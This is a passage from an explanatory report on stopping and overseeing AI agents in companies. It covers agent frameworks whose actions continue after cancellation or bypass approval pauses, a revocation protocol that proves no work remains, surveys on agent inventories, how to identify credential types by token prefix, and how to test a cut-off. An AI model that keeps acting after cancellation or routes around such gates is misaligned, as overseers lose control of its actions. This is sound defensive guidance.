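| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | It has no approval step before actions | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes |

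In the five Python frameworks, actions continued after cancellation when the tool ran on a separate thread, which is a standard arrangement. In three of those frameworks, Khan also tried tools that Python can interrupt, and they stopped cleanly. In LangGraph.js, which runs on JavaScript, even the equivalents of those interruptible tools kept running. An engineer who presses "cancel" probably doesn't know which kind of tool the agent is using.

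Some frameworks handled deadlines better. The OpenAI kit rejects a time limit on a tool it can't interrupt, so a developer learns of the problem before an incident. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the late action had taken effect.

Khan considers actions that take effect after a cancellation less serious than the approval fault, because each cancellation lets through at most the one action in progress. For the invoice agent, that would be one extra draft. The approval fault arises when an agent takes several actions in the same step. The framework pauses the action that needs approval, but the others go ahead, and rejecting the request can't undo them. In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 actions in the same step as the approval request took effect during the pause, while none of the 694 actions that came later or depended on the approval did.

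Language models running the real frameworks triggered the approval fault in 215 of 1,200 runs, but the rate depends heavily on the model and the task. In a separate test on ten tasks written to make the fault possible, GPT-4o combined a sensitive action with another action 14% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 4% of the time. Both models are now old. On a benchmark with more natural tasks, models made their changes one at a time and the fault did not appear. Khan also found 13 public incident reports of related failures, which are useful mainly as evidence that users encounter them.

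Both versions of LangGraph had another fault that matters for payments. If an agent acted and then paused for approval in the same step, LangGraph repeated the action when the run resumed. Temporal, a system for running long jobs reliably, avoided the repeats but still let actions finish after cancellation unless the tool regularly reported back while it worked.

Khan's remedy, SoundGate, is a gate outside the framework that every action has to pass through. It holds actions during a pause and refuses any that arrive from a cancelled run. It blocked all the faults Khan had measured and added about a millisecond to each change an agent made. Like a credential broker, it works only if the agent has no other route to the service. It would have let through the job the invoice agent queued at 2:05, so the queue's worker would have to use the gate as well.

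A stop can also leave the agent with a false account of what happened. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a study of the software that surrounds a model and runs its tools, describes a stop that closed a pending approval request. The software then sent the model a message saying that someone had denied the request and not to retry. If the company restarted the invoice agent the next day, the agent might skip a legitimate payment that nobody had rejected.

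### A worker with two authorisations

Deleting everything that came from the invoice agent would go too far, as a simple cascade would, because the supplier checker also has purchasing's authorisation. But if the checker keeps running, it could finish the invoice agent's jobs. Zhu and Wang deal with both problems by recording the authorisation behind each job as well as behind the worker.

Let *F* be finance's authorisation and *P* be purchasing's. For each job *x*, the record Σ(*x*) lists the smallest sets of authorisations that would be sufficient:

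- Σ(*x*) = {{*F*}, {*P*}} means that either one is enough.
- Σ(*x*) = {{*F*, *P*}} means that the job needs both.

If the company retires *F*, a job that relied on it can continue only if Σ(*x*) contains a set without *F* whose authorisations are all still valid. The first job can continue because {*P*} is enough, but the second has to stop.

Even the first job doesn't continue automatically. The record also shows which set the job is using. If the job is using {*F*}, the system must reauthorise the remaining work under {*P*} and update the record in a single step, without changing or widening the work. Relabelling the job as purchasing's is not enough to keep it running.

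This rule checks whether purchasing's authorisation covers the job, but not whether anyone in purchasing wants it. If purchasing lets the checker look up any supplier's bank details, a harmful lookup that the invoice agent requested might qualify. During an incident, the company should have a person approve each job that moves to the second authorisation.

### Proving that nothing is left

Zhu and Wang's protocol determines whether a retired authorisation can still have an effect anywhere. Suppose the invoice agent has been working under version 5 of finance's authorisation.

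1. The company permanently retires version 5. From then on, nobody can use it to issue, renew, pass on or widen any permission. The same record fixes the list of services involved and the messages already in transit.
2. The protocol finds every job that is using version 5, including jobs that other agents are doing.
3. Each service that can produce an effect puts up a barrier. It then refuses any new effect that relies on version 5, even if the agent queued the job earlier. If the service had already committed to an effect before the barrier went up, it issues a receipt for it.
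4. The services account for every message in transit. Each one must end with a known recipient accepting it, a barrier refusing it, or a deadline that the service enforces running out.
5. Each service signs a report, and a verifier combines the reports into one result.

The result is "quiescent" if no service on the list can produce a new effect under version 5. It is "not quiescent" if the verifier has found work that is still live, and "indeterminate" if evidence is missing or contradictory. The verifier can't change either of the last two results to "quiescent" just because time has passed without trouble.

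The barriers are necessary because retiring version 5 affects only new permissions, and the queued job already has its permission. The service also has to do the check itself, when it produces the effect. Santos-Grueiro (2026) found in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* that notices and status tools helped agents obey changes to their authorisation, but someone may still revoke an agent's access just after the agent last checked.

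Each service orders events in its own log. The protocol requires every effect a service accepted under version 5 to come before the barrier in that service's log. It never compares positions in different services' logs, so their clocks don't have to agree.

Messages in transit must be checked separately, because two services can both correctly report no outstanding work while a message is travelling between them. The protocol matches messages by identifier instead of counting them, because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out in the total.

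Some services don't provide enough evidence to show whether all work has stopped. For example, if a bank gives the company no way to list pending payments, refuse them or confirm that they have ended, the company can't tell whether a delayed payment is still pending. A verifier that reports "quiescent" on this evidence will sometimes be wrong, while one that never does will miss the cases where everything has stopped. Zhu and Wang prove that no verifier can avoid both problems with this evidence, so the correct result is "indeterminate".

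### Testing the barrier

Zhu and Wang tested a working version of the protocol on 17 cases whose expected outcomes were set in advance. In the main comparison, only the controller's response changed. Each time, the worker had already scheduled an effect before anyone tried to stop it, and it acknowledged the cancellation but then attempted the effect anyway.

| What the controller did | Cases | What happened to the late effect |
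|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 | The service accepted it both times |
| Also retired the old authorisation | 1 | The service accepted it |
| Also put up a barrier | 2 | The service refused it both times |
| Did all three, then restarted or used a process with old information | 2 | The service refused it both times |

Other cases tested missing evidence, messages in transit, shared work and attempts to reuse records. All 17 had the expected outcome. Six ended as quiescent, three as not quiescent and two as indeterminate. The remaining six tested something else, such as whether the system refused a job with only one of the two authorisations it needed.

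A separately written checker agreed with the results of all 17 cases. Zhu and Wang then altered recorded runs in 44 ways, for example by changing the order of events so that a message was sent after the old authorisation was retired. They recalculated the digital fingerprints each time so that a simple tamper check would pass. The checker rejected all 44 altered records, so it was testing the order and meaning of events as well as the fingerprints.

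These are good tests of the protocol's logic. The first three rows of the table use the same late effect, so they show that the barrier stopped it. But the effects were harmless entries in a local file, and the tests involved no outside service. Seventeen chosen cases can't show how often real shutdowns leave work behind, how long the protocol takes or whether payment providers would support it. The next useful test would use a real queue and payment service, with deliberate network failures.

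The mathematical proofs cover far more situations than the tests, but they depend on assumptions that many companies would struggle to meet. The hardest may be that every route to an effect passes through a service on the company's list, because one forgotten webhook makes that false.

Moon Lee's *From Revocation to Closure* (2026), a technical note for the RISU Institute, focuses on the evidence that an agent is finished. According to Zhu and Wang, Lee's method groups that evidence under authority, execution, commitment and operational state, then checks it against the requirements declared for the shutdown. In the invoice example, the company might have to show that the agent can't get a token, has no running processes or pending payments, and won't be restarted by a schedule or webhook.

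Lee's method verifies a shutdown but doesn't carry it out. Zhu and Wang's protocol sets up the barriers and collects evidence that a method like Lee's could then check. A company whose services don't support the protocol could still use Lee's four headings as a checklist.

### Shutting down Amira's nightly run

At night the invoice agent uses its own account. When the engineer finds the repeated drafts at 2:10, a practical order would be:

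1. Block the agent's identity at the credential broker and the payment system, so that its next request fails.
2. Disable its account, and revoke its refresh token and any tokens that other agents obtained from its tokens.
3. Save its logs and task identifiers, then cancel its tasks and end its process.
4. Find the queued jobs, timers, webhooks and reservations it created, and remove them. If the payment system can refuse jobs by their origin, set that barrier first. If not, pause the queue.
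5. Ask each service what happened to each job, and list every job without a clear answer as indeterminate.
6. Have a person cancel the duplicate drafts and release any budget they were holding.
7. Authorise any shared work that should continue under purchasing's authority, then restart the queue.

The engineer blocks the agent before cancelling its work because a running agent could otherwise start new work, or retry old work, during the cancellations. The engineer also collects the logs before ending the process, since they may be the only list of what the agent started.

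A separate identity makes the first two steps possible without locking Amira out. It also makes the fourth much easier if the queue and the scheduler record who created each item. If the agent had used Amira's access, a search under her name would also find the reminders and reports she scheduled herself, and the engineer might not know which to delete. A delegated token would help here only if those systems kept the agent's name as well as hers, and many workers may record only their own account.

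Giving the agent its own identity doesn't make a server honour a cancellation, and it doesn't add a barrier that the payment system's developers didn't build. It also can't reverse a draft or recall an email. Pausing the whole queue would delay other people's payments too, even if the company had carefully separated the agent's account from theirs.

Amira can still sign in at eight and work on other invoices. But she and her colleagues shouldn't approve drafts for the affected suppliers until someone has dealt with the indeterminate jobs. They also shouldn't resend a job just because its result is missing. Zhou and Zhang warn that a retry can repeat an operation whose outcome is unknown, which here could create another duplicate. If an outside service never returns a clear result, the finance team will have to compare its records with the supplier's or the bank's.

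## How an organisation finds out which kind of token each agent uses

To shut down Amira's agent in the right order, the engineer has to know that it uses its own account at night. Many organisations don't know this about their agents. Postman, which sells tools for building and testing APIs (the interfaces programs use to access a service), surveyed nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives. *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that about four in ten hadn't worked out how credentials and identity should work for agents. Three in ten let agents log in with the same credentials as any other program, so the company has no separate identity to cut off. Fewer than a quarter kept a list of their agents, and 9% had a process for retiring one.

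Better-organised companies may still let agents share credentials. Postman asked companies whether they design their APIs before the software around them. Those that do were more likely to keep an inventory of agents and to give each agent its own identity, but 43.2% of them also let agents share ordinary credentials, compared with 23.0% of companies that don't work this way at all. The companies that design APIs first run more agents, which may explain the difference. Postman warns that many respondents in this group were executives and directors, who may not know what their teams do from day to day.

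The Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) found that 21% of organisations kept a real-time registry of their agents, 32% had records that weren't updated in real time, and 8% had no registry. The alliance, an industry body, surveyed 285 IT and security professionals in September and October 2025. Strata Identity, which sells identity software for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026).

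In the same survey, reported in the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), 28% could reliably trace an agent's actions "to a human or system" across all their environments, and another 46% could do so only in some. Strata Identity's *CSA Survey Report 2026* (2026) describes the same 28% as able to trace actions to a human sponsor, which is a stronger claim. A company that traces a payment to a shared account called finance-automation has traced it to a system, but may not know who is responsible for it.

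A later Cloud Security Alliance survey, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), found from 228 responses in January 2026 that 68% of organisations could not clearly tell agents and people apart. Part of the reason is that 43% used shared service accounts for agents and 31% let agents work under human identities.

Vendors paid for all these surveys, and the answers reflect what respondents believe about their own organisations, which can be wrong. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) surveyed 418 professionals for the vendor Token Security and found that 68% were highly confident that they could see their agents, yet 82% had discovered an unknown agent in the past year.

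### Where to look for agents

A company can search for agents in five places. The early searches cover many agents with little effort, and the later ones take more work but find some agents that the others miss.

The search should begin with app grants and application registrations, both in the identity provider and in each major service, such as mail, documents, chat and code. An administrator can list each application's name, the user who approved it, its scopes and, if the service records it, when it was last used. This finds agents that employees connected by clicking "allow", and such agents are common. In *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it*, Markovic (2026) describes data from customers of Nudge Security, which tracks employees' use of AI tools. Of these organisations, 74% had at least one Anthropic integration and 67% had an OpenAI integration.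 Most of the integrations were OAuth grants.

A grant shows that an agent could get access, but not that anyone still uses the agent, because grants often remain after an employee stops using the tool. The lists also leave out agents that use a password, a browser session or a personal token. The identity provider may have no record of consent that an employee gave directly on another company's page.

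The administrator should next find out who created each service account and long-lived key, which programs use it and when it was last active. Checking the administration page of every platform where employees can build agents also helps, because these agents may not appear anywhere else. Nudge found that organisations with agents had a median of seven, and more than half had agents on at least two platforms. Some platforms give an agent its own bot account, but many agents use their creator's grant or key, or a connection that a team shares. A list of service accounts misses the agents that use their creator's access, and it shows three agents on one shared account as a single entry.

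The third search is for credentials stored on laptops and servers and in code. Many services begin their tokens with a recognisable prefix, so a scanner can find them in settings files, scripts and logs. BoostSecurity's *GitHub Token Detector*, the documentation for one such scanner, lists six GitHub prefixes, each for a different type of token. The scanner rates every match as critical, so the rating doesn't help an administrator decide which token to deal with first. The scanner's report should contain a fingerprint of each token instead of the token itself, or the report will be a file of working credentials.

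Pattern searches don't identify every credential. GitHub says that many of its older tokens were 40-character strings that looked like other encoded data. In April 2026 it began moving its app installation tokens to a new format, which a search for exactly 40 characters may miss. Passwords have no standard pattern. A scan of the company's machines also can't find a credential that an outside vendor stores in its own cloud, and finding a token on a laptop doesn't show whether an agent uses it.

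Network and MCP gateway logs can show which agents are active. An administrator can look for traffic to AI companies, calls to MCP servers, and accounts that send requests at a steady rate through the night. A gateway log may record which tool an agent called. But many agents run on a cloud platform and fetch data directly from another cloud service, so their traffic never crosses the company's network. An agent on a laptop can also use an MCP server on the same laptop without sending anything through the gateway.

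Finally, the company should ask the people whose names have come up. Specific questions work better than a general request to declare any AI tools:

- What does this agent do, and who gives it instructions?
- Does it run when you aren't there?
- Which credential does it use in each system?
- What would stop working if we turned it off tonight?

People forget agents they set up months ago, and some of those people have left the company. Others may keep quiet if they expect to lose a useful tool. Clinton's warning that refusals lead people to hide their agents applies here, so the company should promise to replace an unsafe connection where it can, rather than just remove it.

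Suppose Amira's company finishes all five searches and finds the agent's own account, a grant for the invoice application under Amira's name, and a personal token in a settings file on her laptop. She created the token the week she first tried the agent, then forgot about it. An engineer who disabled the agent's account and removed the grant would have left that token working.

### Identifying a token on four platforms

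After finding a credential, the company needs to know whose account it belongs to. For each of four platforms, the table shows the clearest sign of whose account it is, and what happens to the credential if the company shuts out the person who set up the agent.

| Platform | Sign of a person's access | Sign of an app, bot or role | After the person is shut out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Prefix `ghp_`, `github_pat_`, `gho_` or `ghu_` | Prefix `ghs_` | The person's tokens can't reach the company's private code, but the app's access continues |
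| Slack | Prefix `xoxp-` | Prefix `xoxb-` | The user token stops, but the bot token continues |
| Microsoft Entra | An `scp` field in the token | A `roles` field and no `scp` field | The person can't get new tokens, but the application can |
| AWS | `IAMUser` in the log, if the user is a person | `AssumedRole` in the log, if a program took on the role | The person's keys and sessions may need separate action, but the agent's role continues |

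GitHub publishes the prefix, lifetime and account type of each kind of token. Tokens that begin with `ghp_` or `github_pat_` are personal tokens. The older `ghp_` tokens are long-lived, and the owner of a newer `github_pat_` token can set it to last up to a year or never expire. Tokens that begin with `gho_` or `ghu_` come from an app grant. A `ghu_` token lasts eight hours and can come with a refresh token that lasts six months. A `ghs_` token belongs to an installed app and lasts an hour. A `ghs_` token represents the agent's own identity only if the app runs a single agent.

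According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, a personal token can never do more than its owner can. If the company removes Amira from its GitHub organisation, her token loses access to the private code there. The token may still exist, because her GitHub account may belong to her. *GitHub API Tokens*, an unsigned guide, describes how an automated job that relied on a colleague's token fails when the colleague leaves. GitHub recommends an app for long-lived integrations.

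In Slack, a user token acts as the person who approved it, and a bot token acts as the app's bot. The prefix usually shows which kind a token is, although tokens that Slack replaces automatically have `xoxe.` in front of the usual prefix. An administrator can also check by sending the token to Slack's `auth.test` method, which returns the account behind it and, for a bot, a `bot_id`. Deactivating Amira's Slack account stops her user tokens, but a bot she installed keeps its access, so somebody else needs to take responsibility for it.

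Microsoft Entra's access tokens have no prefix that shows which kind they are, so the administrator has to decode one and read its fields, as with the delegated token for Amira's agent. The `scp` field lists the scopes that an application may use on behalf of a signed-in user. If the token has no `scp` field and its permissions appear under `roles`, the application is acting for itself. A user's token may also contain `roles`, so the administrator has to check both fields. The administrator should decode the token on a company machine, because pasting it into a public website could give a stranger a working credential.

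Microsoft calls any token with a signed-in user's permissions "delegated", even if the token names only the user and the registered application. In this report so far, a delegated token also names the individual agent. An administrator who sees "delegated" in Entra should therefore check whether the payment system could refuse this agent without refusing every other agent that the application runs.

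Entra also records user sign-ins separately from service principal sign-ins. If Amira's account is disabled, the application can't get new tokens for her, but an access token it already holds may work until it expires or the service receives notice of the change. Disabling her account doesn't affect tokens the application gets for itself.

On AWS, the best evidence is in CloudTrail, which records requests to AWS services. Each entry has a `userIdentity` section that includes a type. `IAMUser` means the request used an account created inside AWS, and `AssumedRole` means someone or something temporarily took on a role. Long-term access keys begin with `AKIA` and temporary ones with `ASIA`.

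Neither type proves whether the requester was a person or an agent. Companies often create IAM users for programs, and employees who sign in through AWS's single sign-on service take on roles. The names of those employees' roles begin with `AWSReservedSSO_`, which can help identify them. To recognise an agent's role, the administrator has to rely on the company's own naming rule.

Shutting a person out of AWS can take several steps. If an administrator deletes Amira's IAM user password, she can't sign in to the web console, but her access keys still work until someone deactivates them. If she uses single sign-on, disabling her account prevents new sessions, but a role session she or her agent has already started can last for up to 12 hours.

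### When the log names only Amira

A prefix or field shows which account a token belongs to, but not who is using it. Amira's valid personal token looks the same whether she, her agent or a thief sends it. Markovic reports that Nudge tells customers, "Your logs show the employee, not the agent".

Investigators can look for indirect signs that an agent made a request, such as an unfamiliar network address or a label naming an agent. Twenty requests a minute at two in the morning probably didn't come from someone typing, but they might have come from a conventional script that Amira scheduled. An agent running on her laptop during the day shares her address and may work no faster than she does. These signs can support a guess about one entry, but they are weak grounds for accusing her of approving a fraudulent payment.

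Comparing the payment system's log with the agent's own records gives much better evidence. According to Clinton, Claude Cowork's activity records include each tool call's duration and session. If Cowork recorded a call to draft a 4,200-euro payment at 10:15:03 and the payment system logged the same draft a second later, the agent almost certainly created that draft.

The lack of a matching record is harder to interpret, because Amira may have drafted the payment herself or used an agent that the company doesn't know about. Keeping the records can also raise privacy questions. Cowork's export includes the content of users' prompts by default, so Clinton advises companies to settle any such questions before turning the export on.

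The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that every significant action by an agent leave a record of the agent, the person it acted for, the resource, the decision and the reason for it. The record should also contain an identifier that links related events across agents. With it, an investigator could follow one invoice from the invoice agent to the supplier checker without matching timestamps by hand.

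If the logs still can't separate the two, the company can give the agent a new credential of its own and ask Amira to delete the old token. Requests that use the new credential then come from the agent, or from someone who has stolen it. Any later attempt to use the old token comes from something the company hasn't found yet. This won't explain last month's payment, but it should help the company resolve the next dispute.

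### Testing the cut-off before an incident

Even a well-documented token may not behave as the company expects. In the survey of 228 professionals, the Cloud Security Alliance found that 49% contained agents by disabling identities or revoking tokens, the most common method, and another 42% by shutting down the machine or environment where the agent ran. A company can try these steps on a test agent to find out whether they would work.

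The trial needs a copy of the payment system with invented invoices, a test user with the same role as Amira, and a copy of the agent with test credentials. The token lifetimes and the services' revocation settings should match those in the real system. The trial should not use Amira's real account, since a mistake could lock her out or draft a real payment.

1. Have the user and the agent each read an invoice and draft a payment, to confirm that both have access.
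2. Write down which credential the engineer will revoke, and what should happen to the agent and the user.
3. Set the agent to read a test invoice every ten seconds and to queue one payment draft for later.
4. Revoke the agent's access, using the same controls and instructions as the on-call engineer, and note the time.
5. Record the agent's last successful call. Then restart the agent and have it try to renew its token.
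6. Have the user continue in the open session, then sign out, sign in again and draft another payment. Check the user's other agents too.
7. Wait until the longest-lived token would have expired, and check whether the queued draft appeared.
8. Restore the agent's access, disable the test user, and see whether the agent stops.

The ten-second interval lets the company measure the delay to within about ten seconds. For a 60-minute token, the trial has to last more than an hour, especially if the payment system accepts tokens for a few minutes after they expire. If the company stops after five minutes, it could mistake a slow revocation for a failed one.

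The result depends on both the agent and the user:

| Does the agent stop? | Does the user keep working? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The company can cut off the agent alone |
| Yes | No | The agent and the user share a credential or session |
| No | Yes | The agent has another credential, or a service hasn't applied the revocation |
| No | No | The engineer revoked the user's access, but the agent has another credential |

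The last result would be the worst during an incident, because the company would have locked out the person who knows the invoices best and left the agent running. Amira's forgotten personal token could cause this result. If an engineer ended her login sessions at the identity provider, she would have to sign in again, but a payment system that checks the personal token separately would still accept that token.

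The final step, which prepares the company for Amira's departure, is to close a test user's account. An agent that is supposed to belong to the finance team should keep running. If it stops, it depends on a person's access somewhere, even if this contradicts the documentation.

A trial in a copy of the system can't reveal a credential that exists only in the real one. The company should therefore repeat a small part of the trial with the real agent at a quiet time, after warning the finance team. Blocking the agent for ten minutes and watching for further calls would reveal an undocumented token in use at that time, but would miss one that the agent uses only at the end of the month. The test is also worth repeating when the company changes the agent's tools, connects it to another system or moves it to a new platform.

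### Choosing a token for each agent

To decide which token each agent should have, the company needs to know who directs the agent, whether it runs unattended, how many people it serves and how much harm it could do.

An agent should have its own account if several people direct it or if it does a team's work unattended. If one person directs the agent and is present while it works, a delegated token is best, as long as the service can read the agent's name and refuse only that agent. Otherwise, the company should use a narrowly scoped token from an app grant.

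The more harm an agent could do, the stricter its other controls should be. An agent that can move money, delete records, change permissions or send private data outside the company should never use a human credential. It also needs short-lived tokens, a person's approval for its most serious actions, and a broker or gateway where an engineer can block it immediately. The company can accept a simpler arrangement for an agent that could do little damage.

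| Agent | Who directs it | Unattended? | Whom it serves | Possible harm | Suitable token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amira's mail sorter | Amira | Yes | Amira | Low, if it can only read and label mail | App grant token with only those scopes |
| Invoice agent by day | Amira | No | Amira | High | Delegated token, plus the agent's own right to read purchase orders |
| Invoice agent at night | Finance team | Yes | Finance team | High | The agent's own account |
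| Assistant in a shared channel | Several colleagues | Sometimes | The whole channel | Depends on its tools | The agent's own account |
| Browser agent that compares office chairs | Amira | No | Amira | Low, if it can't place an order | Her browser session, if the shop offers nothing else and permits it |

The mail sorter runs unattended, but it handles only Amira's mail. A separate account would still need access to her mailbox, so creating one would add work without reducing what the agent can read. If the agent could also send mail, the risk would be much higher and the company should reconsider.

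The invoice agent appears twice because the rule applies separately to its daytime and nightly runs.

The Coalition for Secure AI sorts agents by their capability and the sensitivity of what they can reach. It allows narrow, short-lived service accounts for simple agents that handle public information, but asks for its full set of controls on capable agents that handle money, personal data or system administration. Its six-level scale of autonomy runs from fixed scripts at L0 to agents with broad decision-making authority at L5. An invoice-processing agent is its example for L3, the lowest level it treats as highly capable. Amira's agent therefore belongs in the strictest group, even though it only drafts payments.

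A draft isn't a payment, but hundreds of convincing drafts could wear down the people who approve them. The Coalition's scheme is less useful for choosing between a delegated token and a separate account, because it doesn't take into account how many people an agent serves. Clinton's test, whether someone is watching and can answer for the result, is a better basis for that choice.

### A registry entry for Amira's agent

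The company should record each decision in an agent registry, where the on-call engineer can find it. The Cloud Security Alliance found that 60% of organisations kept registry information in a custom or standalone database and 42% in an identity provider, so some used more than one place. Keeping several records is manageable if the company decides which one is authoritative. Otherwise, an engineer may find two entries that list different accounts to disable.

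The first five rows below are the five groups of fields in the Coalition's registry. They identify the agent and its owner but omit its permissions and how to stop it. Help Net Security's *A five-part inventory for your AI agent credentials* (2026) presents a broader list from Roy Katmor, who runs the identity company Orchid. It covers an agent's owner and purpose, the tools it can reach, its credentials, the authority it has in practice and its behaviour while running. The remaining rows draw on that list and on what the engineer would need at two in the morning.

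| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier and version | `invoice-agent-north`, version 3.2 |
| Allowed identities and how they are bound | By day, delegated tokens that name the analyst and this agent. At all times, its own account, with a key held on the northern office's server |
| Lifecycle state | Active |
| Owner and contact | Finance team, through the accounts-payable manager or the finance on-call line |
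| Capability and risk | High capability (L3), high risk |
| Purpose | Compare invoices with purchase orders and draft payments for approval |
| Permissions | Read invoices, draft payments, read purchase orders. No payment approvals or payroll |
| Token lifetimes | 5 minutes for drafting payments, 60 minutes for reading |
| Other agents it can instruct | Supplier checker |
| Normal behaviour | No more than 40 drafts a night, all before 6 a.m. |
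| How to stop it | Block it at the broker and payment system, disable its account, revoke tokens obtained from its tokens, then clear its queued work |
| Last cut-off trial | December 2, 2026. Last successful draft 4 minutes 40 seconds after revocation; test user unaffected |

The agent's registry entry names its credentials but doesn't contain them, because a registry of working keys would be an obvious target for attackers. The entry also records the agent's normal behaviour, so the company can compare what it approved with what the agent does. If the agent produced 41 drafts one night, the monitoring system could alert the on-call engineer, who would find instructions for stopping the agent in the same entry.

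Writing this entry is part of the Coalition's first adoption phase, "Visibility". In that phase, an organisation finds and registers all its agents, stops using shared accounts, and starts keeping logs that nobody can alter. For Amira's company, this means replacing the finance-automation account with separate accounts for the invoice, expenses and supplier-registration agents, and deleting the old token on Amira's laptop.

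The Coalition places short-lived tokens for higher-risk agents in its second phase. The invoice agent should get them sooner because it already drafts payments overnight. While registering all its agents, the company could move the few that handle money to short-lived tokens.

To check whether the first phase is complete, the company can choose a recent night and try to determine from its logs which agents were active, what each one was allowed to do, and for whom each one acted. If the payment system shows 30 drafts from an account that isn't in the registry, the company has missed an agent or failed to record one of its identities.

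The Coalition leaves fully automated discovery until its third phase, so people will have to repeat the searches themselves until then. A monthly check of grants, service accounts and recent activity would find many new agents before their creators forget about them. When a check finds a credential that nobody recognises, the administrator should suspend it before deleting it, if the service allows that. A job that runs only at the end of the quarter may depend on it.
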